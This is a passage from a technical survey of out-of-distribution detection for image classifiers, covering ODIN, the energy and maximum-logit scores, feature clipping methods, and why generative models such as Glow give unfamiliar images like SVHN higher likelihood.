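| MNIST, 5,000 | 97% / 98% | 79% | 96% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 86% / 88% | 90% | 91% | 69% |

With 500 digits, the single network's AUROC on characters from other alphabets was 15%, which is worse than guessing. It was usually more confident about a foreign character than about a digit. The Bayesian network was also a much better classifier at this size, which may explain some of its advantage in detection. But with 5,000 digits the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, and the Bayesian one still led by 16 points in AUROC.

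On CIFAR-10, the lead shrank to less than one point. Both networks there started from weights trained on ImageNet, which the Bayesian network used to set its prior. The single network had therefore learned from far more than 5,000 images, so the shortage of data that favours Bayesian methods was largely gone. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, total entropy scored 83% for both networks.

Disagreement between networks does not seem to have been the main signal of an OOD input, since mutual information, which measures it, was about level with total entropy on MNIST and far behind it on CIFAR-10. On textures its AUROC was 56%, against 97% for total entropy. The sampled networks evidently were uncertain about textures but agreed in their uncertainty, as when two networks both give 50/50. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10, since mutual information did much better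 with the more flexible prior they used for MNIST. That fits D'Angelo and Henning's view that whether Bayesian uncertainty can detect OOD inputs depends on the prior.

Raina and Schmah got their best average results by averaging the logits over the sampled networks and then applying scores designed for single networks, which do not measure disagreement directly. On CIFAR-10, the largest averaged logit reached an AUROC of 93%, compared with 91% for the largest logit of an ordinary network. With 1,000 digits, the same change raised the AUROC from 50% to 94%. Raina and Schmah did not compare their networks with deep ensembles, which had been the strongest method in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

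## ODIN and other scores from a classifier's outputs, from 2017

Bayesian detectors average the outputs of many networks, or of many runs of one network, for every input. Other researchers kept the single trained classifier and looked for a better score from it. The best-known result is ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017 in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on a trained network without retraining. It still uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but it first slightly alters the input and flattens the probabilities.

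### The algorithm

Let z₁(x), …, z_K(x) be the logits for an input x, and let ŷ be the class with the largest one. At temperature T, the probability of that class is

S(x; T) = exp(z_ŷ(x)/T) / (exp(z₁(x)/T) + … + exp(z_K(x)/T))

With T = 1 this is the ordinary MSP. ODIN then proceeds in five steps:

1. Run the network on x and compute S(x; T) at a high temperature, usually T = 1000.
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast log S would change if that value changed.
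3. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises log S, which gives the altered input x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
4. Run the network on x̃ and compute S(x̃; T).
5. Accept the input as ID if S(x̃; T) is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise.

The classifier still predicts the label from the original image, so its accuracy does not change. ODIN adds one run of the network and one gradient computation per input.

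### What the temperature does

Dividing the logits by T never changes which class ranks first, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher score. For example, a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks might give a photograph of a dog logits of 10, 6 and −1, in that order, and an OOD image logits of 10, 3 and 3.

| | Dog photograph | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 6, −1 | 10, 3, 3 |
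| Top probability at T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Top probability at T = 1000 | 0.33500 | 0.33489 |

At T = 1 the OOD image scores higher, because the exponential function makes the score depend almost entirely on the gap between the two largest logits, and for the dog image the cat logit is close to the dog logit. At T = 1000 the dog image scores higher, although all the probabilities are then close to one third. In this example the order reverses at a temperature of about 12.

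Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a series expansion. Let Δ_k = z_ŷ − z_k be the lead of the top class over class k. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_ŷ/T) gives S = 1 / Σ_k exp(−Δ_k/T). When T is large, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u + u²/2, so

S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (K − 1)U₁/T + (K − 1)U₂/(2T²))

where U₁ is the average lead over the other K − 1 classes and U₂ is the average squared lead. The score rises and falls with U₁ − U₂/(2T). For the dog photograph, U₁ is 7.5 and U₂ is 68.5. For the OOD image they are 7 and 49.

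A larger U₁ raises the score, and Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a larger U₁. But among images with the same U₁, the ID ones had a larger U₂, which lowers the score. They think this happens because some training classes resemble each other more than others do. A dog looks much more like a cat than a truck, so the top class's leads over the others vary widely, whereas an unfamiliar image may be about equally unlike all the other classes. Raising the temperature shrinks the U₂ term until, in the limit, ODIN without the perturbation ranks inputs by U₁ alone. In practice, raising T above 100 changed little.

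### What the perturbation does

The third step reverses a known attack. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes that push a classifier towards a wrong answer, and ODIN uses the same kind of change to make the classifier surer of the answer it already gives. Each pixel value moves by ε in its own favourable direction, so it contributes ε times the absolute value of its gradient. Adding these up gives, for small ε,

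log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where the 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Every input gains some score, and inputs with steeper gradients gain more. Suppose two images both score 0.900 at T = 1, with gradient norms of 50 and 20. A step of ε = 0.001 raises the first to about 0.946 and the second to about 0.918.

This helps only if ID images have the steeper gradients. Liang and colleagues measured the gradients and found that their norms were usually larger for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images, even when the softmax scores were equal. They did not explain this difference but hoped that later work would. The step must also be small, because with a large ε the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

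### ODIN's results

Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD images were random noise, scenes from the LSUN and iSUN collections, and objects from Tiny ImageNet. To match CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels, they shrank the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN pictures or cropped a patch from each. They also split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing.

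| Network and training data | OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
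| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet, 80 CIFAR-100 classes | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

ODIN became famous for the result in the first row. The same test on the Wide ResNet gave a much smaller gain, although that network classified more accurately, with an error rate of 3.7% against 4.8%. The size of the gain evidently depends on details of the network that have little to do with its accuracy.

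The improvement almost vanished on near-OOD images. The 20 held-out classes come from the same collection as the 80 training classes, and some look alike. Liang and colleagues give the example of a red pepper (held-out), whose logits were much like those of an apple (training). For both pictures, the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. Using a high temperature relies on a difference in the spread of the logits, which was missing here. The best settings for this test were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is almost plain MSP.

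ODIN's score also still partly reflects how hard an image is to classify, so many of the ID images it rejects first are hard ones. When the threshold accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly classified 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

### Tuning without the answers

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset. They set aside 1,000 images from each, picked the values with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and tested on the rest. An engineer deploying a classifier cannot do this, because nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

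They replied that the choice of tuning set appears not to matter much. They tuned on one dataset and tested on the others, with networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets led to the same FPR95 of 7.5% on resized Tiny ImageNet. Tuning on cropped LSUN images raised it to 14.9%, still well below the 40.7% of MSP. The Wide ResNet was more sensitive to the tuning set, with values from 25.5% to 32.9% on the same images. But the experiment covered only scenes, objects and noise, not the held-out CIFAR-100 classes, for which the best temperature was a thousand times lower.

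Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for OOD images. They fixed T at 1000 and chose the ε that gave the highest total score on held-out ID images. They reasoned that a step that greatly raises ID scores should be enough to separate them from OOD scores. This criterion does not measure whether OOD scores rise just as much.

They also redesigned the classifier. A softmax output assumes that the input is ID, so it is really a conditional probability:

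p(y | ID, x) = p(y, ID | x) / p(ID | x)

If an unfamiliar image has a probability of only 0.1 of being ID, and 0.09 of being both ID and a dog, the classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.09 / 0.1 = 90%. Hsu and colleagues therefore computed each logit as a quotient, z_k = h_k(x) / g(x), hoping that h_k would behave like the numerator and g like the denominator. The largest h_k serves as the detection score. In the most robust version, h_k is the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for class k. The divisor g acts as a temperature that the network sets for each input. Without OOD examples, training does not force h_k and g into these roles, and the new design requires retraining the classifier.

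The table gives the FPR95 of DenseNets. For ODIN tuned on OOD images, Hsu and colleagues took the figures from an earlier paper by other researchers, so comparisons with that column are not exact.

| Training data | OOD images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on ID images | Redesigned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
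| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7% | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

Without OOD images to tune on, ODIN lost nearly all of its advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it kept a clear lead over MSP and beat the tuned version on two of the three datasets. The redesigned classifier performed best throughout, though its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about one point lower. A detector of this general kind can therefore work without OOD examples, but part of the original ODIN's success came from tuning on them.

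Hsu and colleagues then tested new classes separately from new styles, using DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. They trained on photographs of half the classes. The table gives the AUROC of each detector. None of the detectors used OOD images for tuning.

| OOD images | Shift | MSP | ODIN | Redesigned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
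| Photographs of new classes | Semantic | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Sketches of known classes | Covariate | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| Sketches of new classes | Both | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| Quick line drawings of known classes | Covariate | 79% | 96% | 97% |
| Quick line drawings of new classes | Both | 81% | 97% | 97% |

ODIN beat MSP wherever the style had changed, but did worse than MSP on photographs of new classes. Those photographs were the only purely semantic shift in the table, and OOD detection mainly targets shifts of that kind.

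### Faulty test images

A second problem was in the data. In *CSI*, a paper on contrastive learning, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) reported that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pictures released with ODIN contained artificial noise from faulty resizing. They showed this with a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for the training images. They then made new test sets by resizing LSUN and ImageNet pictures correctly. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

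| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences only | 96% | 44% | 91% | 53% |
| MSP of a classifier | 91% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Network trained to recognise rotations and shifts | 93% | 82% | 94% | 87% |

A measure of graininess had been as good as MSP at finding these "unfamiliar" scenes and objects, but it was no better than guessing on the corrected images. MSP's detection performance fell by only one to three points, so it had not relied much on the noise. The performance of the network that recognised rotations and shifts fell much more. Some of these changes may be due to the different selection of pictures in the corrected sets.

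Tack and colleagues did not include ODIN in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the noise helped it on resized images. The noise cannot explain the fall from 34.7% to 4.3%, because that test used cropped patches. But cropped patches are also easy to detect, because they contain only a local piece of a scene or object. By a standard measure of the distance between datasets, Liang and colleagues found the cropped Tiny ImageNet images more than four times as far from CIFAR-100 as the resized ones.

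### The maximum logit

At a high temperature, ODIN compares the top logit with the average of the others. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, dropped the comparison and used the top logit itself as the score:

s(x) = max over k of z_k(x)

Their reason was that MSP works poorly when many classes look alike, as ImageNet's many dog breeds do. A clear photograph of a dog may fit two breeds equally well, with logits of 12, 12 and 0, so its MSP is only 50%. An OOD image with logits of 6, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 99.5%. The largest logit ranks the two images correctly, at 12 for the dog and 6 for the OOD image. In the terms of the older literature on reject rules, the dog photograph is ambiguous, but its low MSP wrongly marks it as novel.

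On CIFAR-10, with its ten distinct classes, the change raised the average AUROC only from 90.1% to 90.2%, which may be why it had received little attention. The average rose from 85% to 87% for a network trained on ImageNet, and from 76% to 86% for one trained on the 365 types of scene in Places365. Much of the Places365 gain came from artificial images of coloured blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 other types of scene, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%, while FPR95 worsened slightly, from 88% to 89%.

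The maximum logit also works where MSP does not apply. Some classifiers attach several labels to one picture, such as "person" and "bicycle", and so do not use a softmax. On two such datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, the maximum logit reached AUROCs of 91% and 90%. Applying a softmax to the MS-COCO classifier's logits to obtain an MSP gave an AUROC almost 20 points lower.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that takes in all the logits without turning them into probabilities. They define the energy of an input as

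E(x) = −T log(exp(z₁(x)/T) + … + exp(z_K(x)/T))

and use −E(x) as the detection score, so that a lower energy means a more familiar input. With T = 1, the score is a smooth version of the maximum logit. The dog photograph and the OOD image from the temperature example have the same maximum logit, 10, but their energy scores are 10.018 and 10.002, which is the right order.

The relation to MSP is exact. Taking the logarithm of the softmax at T = 1 gives

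log MSP = max over k of z_k(x) − (−E(x))

MSP therefore subtracts the energy score from the maximum logit. Both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and a house number. The classifier gave them almost the same MSP, 1.00 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

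Liu and colleagues compared the scores on Wide ResNets, averaging over six OOD datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

The energy score was slightly better than ODIN and required no tuning or gradient computation. It also beat MSP on average, but not in every case. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC on textures was 85.2%, compared with 88.5% for MSP, although its FPR95 was better.

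A high temperature helps ODIN but made the energy score worse. When T is large, −E(x) is approximately T log K plus the average logit. T log K is the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs by their average logit, regardless of how far the top class's logit exceeds the others.

Liu and colleagues also justified the score theoretically. In an energy-based model, the density of an input is p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z at T = 1, where Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. Z is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If a classifier's energy were that of such a model, ranking inputs by −E(x) would be the same as ranking them by density, which Bishop had wanted to do with a separate model in 1994.

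But training a classifier does not ensure this. Adding 100 to all of an image's logits raises its energy score by 100 but does not change its softmax, and therefore does not change its training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID inputs overall because it raises the logit of the correct class. Since the loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, however, the case for the score rests mainly on the experiments.

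Training on the energy directly can fix its level. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on ID images and a large collection of web images, penalising high energy on the ID images and low energy on the web images. FPR95 fell to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to be uncertain about the additional images, gave 8.5% and 58.1%. Both methods need a suitable collection of OOD images, so they lack the main convenience of post-hoc scores.

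### Clipping the features

The scores so far start from the logits. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the features one layer earlier, from which the network computes the logits. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all the features had nearly the same average value over ID images. On OOD images, a few features had very large values, which could raise a logit on their own.

ReAct, short for "rectified activations", limits every feature to a maximum c and then computes the logits as usual:

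h̄_i(x) = min(h_i(x), c)

Suppose a logit is the sum of four features. An ID image with features 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 has a logit of 3.2, and an OOD image with features 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1 has a logit of 4.4. Clipping each feature at c = 1 leaves the ID logit at 3.2 and lowers the OOD logit to 1.4. Clipping also bounds the logits, whereas Hein and colleagues had proved that in ordinary ReLU networks they grow without limit as an input moves away from the data. The bound may still allow very high confidence.

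Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of feature values on ID images lay below it. They chose the percentage using images of random noise instead of the OOD test sets. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 45% with c at the 99th percentile, 31% at the 90th and 75% at the 65th. The table gives FPR95 without and with clipping, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
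| MSP | 56.7% → 53.8% | 80.7% → 75.5% | 67.0% → 58.3% |
| ODIN | 31.1% → 28.8% | 66.2% → 59.9% | 56.5% → 44.1% |
| Energy | 35.6% → 32.9% | 71.9% → 59.6% | 58.4% → 31.4% |

Clipping improved all three scores on all three datasets, and helped the energy score most on ImageNet. In that case, FPR95 fell from 56% to 20% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but only from 54% to 47% on textures. Clipping lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but an engineer can avoid this loss by using the original features to classify and the clipped ones only to detect.

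### Rescaling, and networks of another kind

Later methods changed the features in other ways. ASH (2023) sets the smaller features to zero and scales up the rest. According to *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing features makes detection worse and that scaling alone, in a method called SCALE, works better.

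Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, went back one step further. A convolutional network computes many small grids of numbers, called channels, and averages each grid to get one feature. The average hides how the numbers are distributed. A grid with values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with values 1, 1, 1 and 1, but their peaks are 4 and 1. Catalyst takes the peak of each channel, or its average or standard deviation, clips it, and adds up the results to obtain a factor γ(x). It then multiplies an existing score by that factor:

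s(x) = γ(x) × (−E(x))

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Catalyst lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 57% to between 28% and 30%. Combining Catalyst with ReAct gave an FPR95 of 17%, compared with 22% for SCALE. The gain over SCALE was marginal in telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which Hassan and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the features that the network computes for the two datasets. Their other CIFAR results include the resized LSUN images that Tack and colleagues had warned about six years earlier.

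These methods were developed on convolutional networks with ReLU units, and some of them fail badly on other kinds of network. In *DAVIS* (2026), a second paper on statistics that averaging discards, Hassan and colleagues also tested the older scores on Swin-B, a transformer, which relates parts of an image to one another through a mechanism called attention. The ResNet-50 figures below come from *Catalyst* and are averages over four OOD datasets, while the Swin-B figures are averages over five.

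| Detector | ResNet-50, FPR95 | Swin-B, FPR95 | Swin-B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65% | 61% | 82% |
| ODIN | 56% | 86% | 46% |
| Energy | 57% | 78% | 62% |
| ReAct | 31% | 59% | 85% |
| ASH | 23% | 99% | 17% |
| SCALE | 22% | 98% | 29% |

On the ResNet-50, newer methods generally did better than older ones. On Swin-B, only ReAct improved on the 2016 baseline, and the two methods that had done best on the ResNet-50 usually ranked OOD images above ID ones. *CORE* (2026) found that ASH performed near chance on another transformer and offers an explanation. ASH assumes that most features are close to zero, as they are after ReLU units, but transformers normalise their features, which spreads the values more evenly. Some newer scores still work well on other recent designs. On ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, the energy score had an FPR95 of 50% and SCALE 49%, against 78% for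 MSP.

The best result for Swin-B in *DAVIS*, an FPR95 of 37%, came from the features rather than the logits. Hassan and colleagues added each channel's standard deviation to the features and scored each image by its distance from the nearest training images.

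## Generative models give unfamiliar images higher likelihood, 2018

A classifier learns only the features that distinguish its classes. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) describe a hypothetical classifier that identifies the class from the first pixel and ignores the rest of the image, so it would be confident about any image with a suitable first pixel. A generative density model should not have this weakness, because it learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. It assigns every image x a probability density p(x), called the likelihood, and a detector can use log p(x) as its score, as Bishop proposed in 1994.

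Training a generative density model raises the average log p(x) of the training images. Since the density must integrate to one over all possible images, raising it in some places lowers it in others. By 2018, neural density models could fit photographs well enough to generate new ones, and many researchers expected them to assign low density to unfamiliar inputs.

### How the models compute a likelihood

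An autoregressive model predicts an image one value at a time, row by row from the top left, and multiplies the predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3,072. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) used a softmax over the 256 possible levels for each value. The paper's PixelCNN is a convolutional network whose masks hide the current value and all later ones, so it can compute every prediction for a given image in parallel.

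A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), describes an image by a vector z of unobserved, or latent, variables. An encoder network gives a distribution q(z | x) over the vectors that could have produced x, and a decoder network gives p(x | z). The exact likelihood is an integral over all z, which is too hard to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

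log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second penalises the encoder when its output differs from the prior p(z). As *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains, the bound holds because the gap between its two sides is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative.

A normalizing flow computes the likelihood exactly. It uses an invertible function f to turn the image into a latent vector z = f(x) of the same size, and assumes that z follows a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives

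log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

The matrix ∂f/∂x contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. In one dimension, if z = f(x) = 2x and z is a standard Gaussian, x is half as spread out as z, so its peak density is 0.80, compared with 0.40 for z.

For 3,072 dimensions the determinant would usually take too long to compute, so flows are built from layers whose determinants are easy to compute. An affine coupling layer splits its input into halves a and b, copies b, and replaces a with exp(s(b)) × a + t(b), where s and t are neural networks. The layer is easy to undo because b is unchanged, and its log-determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Kingma and Dhariwal's *Glow* (2018) places an invertible matrix between coupling layers to mix the channels at each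 position, an operation called a 1 × 1 convolution.

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Fewer bits per value mean a more likely image. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous density could rise without limit at exactly those numbers, so researchers first add random noise between 0 and 1 to each value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the resulting average is an upper bound on the bits per value needed to compress the images without loss, using the model's predictions. Uncompressed images take eight bits per value.

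### House numbers more likely than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. They expected the CIFAR-10 model to give lower likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN, and the FashionMNIST model to give lower likelihoods to the digits in MNIST. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

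| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| OOD dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| One constant value | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Over 3,072 dimensions, the CIFAR-10 test images average about 10,640 bits and the house numbers 7,340. The difference of 3,300 bits corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers. For the digits, which have 784 pixels, the difference is about 880 bits. Histograms showed that almost the whole OOD distribution had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers were not responsible. With their own Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 7.5% for SVHN, far worse than guessing.

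Reversing the score would not solve the problem. A detector that treated low likelihood as a sign of familiarity would accept random noise, which the ordinary score easily rejects. It would also fail when the datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST correctly gave clothing images lower likelihood than digits. Whether unfamiliar images get higher or lower likelihood therefore depends on the pair of datasets, and engineers don't know the OOD dataset in advance.

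Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure with larger and more varied training sets. A Glow model trained on CelebA's celebrity faces assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to the faces. A Glow model trained on ImageNet assigned slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, and much higher likelihood to SVHN.

Better generative models have not removed the effect. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found it in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested continuous flows, which transform noise into images by following a learned velocity field. Their model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 10.5% for detecting SVHN, compared with 98.0% when the datasets were swapped.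 A model trained on CelebA had an AUROC of 17.9% for detecting SVHN.

These models do not generate the images they score so highly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, note that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never produced anything like a house number, and that the FashionMNIST model never produced the all-black image. This can happen because the probability of generating a kind of image depends on the volume of the region those images occupy as well as on the density there. Later work on typical sets builds on this distinction between density and probability.

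Convincing samples are therefore poor evidence that a model's densities are suitable for detection. Theis and colleagues had already shown that sample quality and likelihood are only loosely connected. If a good model is mixed with noise so that 99% of its samples are noise, every image keeps at least a hundredth of its original density. The log-likelihood falls by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, out of many thousands.

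### Ruling out possible causes

Nalisnick and colleagues first checked whether the problem was specific to Glow. They trained a PixelCNN and a VAE on the same two datasets, and both gave the OOD images higher likelihood. The three models compute likelihood differently, so the problem is unlikely to come from any one method of computing it.

They then separated the two terms of the change-of-variables formula for the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The latent density p_z(f(x)) was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was much higher and gave them a higher likelihood overall. There was already reason to suspect the volume term, because it rewards a flow for being sensitive to small changes in its input, while many older training methods penalise this sensitivity.

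To test this suspicion, Nalisnick and colleagues built a constant-volume Glow. Its coupling layers only add t(b) to a, without the scaling by exp(s(b)), so they leave volume unchanged. The 1 × 1 convolutions still change volume, but by the same factor for every image, so the volume term cannot favour one image over another. House numbers still received higher likelihood than the training images, so the failure does not require a volume term that varies with the input.

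Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Finally, Nalisnick and colleagues tried an ensemble, which had worked for overconfident classifiers. They trained five Glows from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, but the results were nearly the same as for a single Glow. The average of five densities is at least a fifth of the largest, so one model that gives a house number a very high density is enough to keep the average high.

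### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues also offered an explanation that depends on simple statistics of the datasets. Let p* be the training distribution and q another distribution. Near a point x₀, the log-likelihood is approximately

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀)

where g is the gradient of log p at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now average this over q, average it over p*, and subtract. The constant log p(x₀) cancels. If both distributions have mean x₀, the gradient term averages to zero for each of them, leaving

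E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(C_q − C_p*))

Here C_q and C_p* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the covariances between different pixel values are zero, only the variances v remain:

½ Σ_d H_dd (v_q,d − v_p*,d)

H_dd is negative where the log-density curves downwards, as it does around a peak. If q has the smaller variance, both factors are negative and the result is positive. Data with the same mean and a smaller variance therefore receive a higher average likelihood than the training data.

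A single Gaussian shows the effect. A Gaussian fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 1 gives higher likelihood to data with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Its average log-density is a constant minus half the variance of the data being scored, so the narrower data score higher by 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is about 1,660 bits. If the Gaussian is instead fitted to the narrower data, the wider data score lower by 1.5 nats per dimension, which reproduces the asymmetry between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

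For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived H_dd = −α_c²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and α_c depends on the weights of the 1 × 1 convolutions for colour channel c. They then inserted the measured variances, summed over all pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
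| 2 | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

The predicted advantage of SVHN in average log-likelihood is

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ²

This cannot be negative, whatever the weights are. That would explain why an ensemble did not help and why the gap persisted throughout training. Replacing the latent Gaussian with another distribution whose log-density curves downwards, such as a logistic one, would not change the sign. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

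The argument also fits other observations. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, and a model trained on it gave higher likelihood to all the others tested. SVHN, which has the smallest variance, received the highest likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving pixel values towards the middle grey of 128, the likelihood of both rose. A completely grey image, the end point of that process, had the highest likelihood in the CIFAR-10 test, at 0.589 bits per dimension (lower values mean higher likelihood).

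The derivation depends on strong assumptions, however. The expansion is accurate only near x₀, while real images lie far from the average image. The two means are only roughly equal, differing by up to almost 38 on the 256-level scale. The formula with the channel variances applies to constant-volume flows, not to the ordinary Glow in which the effect first appeared. Even for constant-volume flows, the derivation treats the shift t(b) as constant, although a network computes it from half of the input. Flows use this dependence to model how pixels relate to one another, so the claim that the result holds for any weights is too strong.

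The assumption of zero covariance is the most doubtful, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Suppose a Gaussian model fitted to the training data gives two pixels a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.99. If the pixels in another dataset vary independently with variance 0.5, each pixel varies less than in the training data, but the average log-density is about 24 lower because the two pixels often have dissimilar values.

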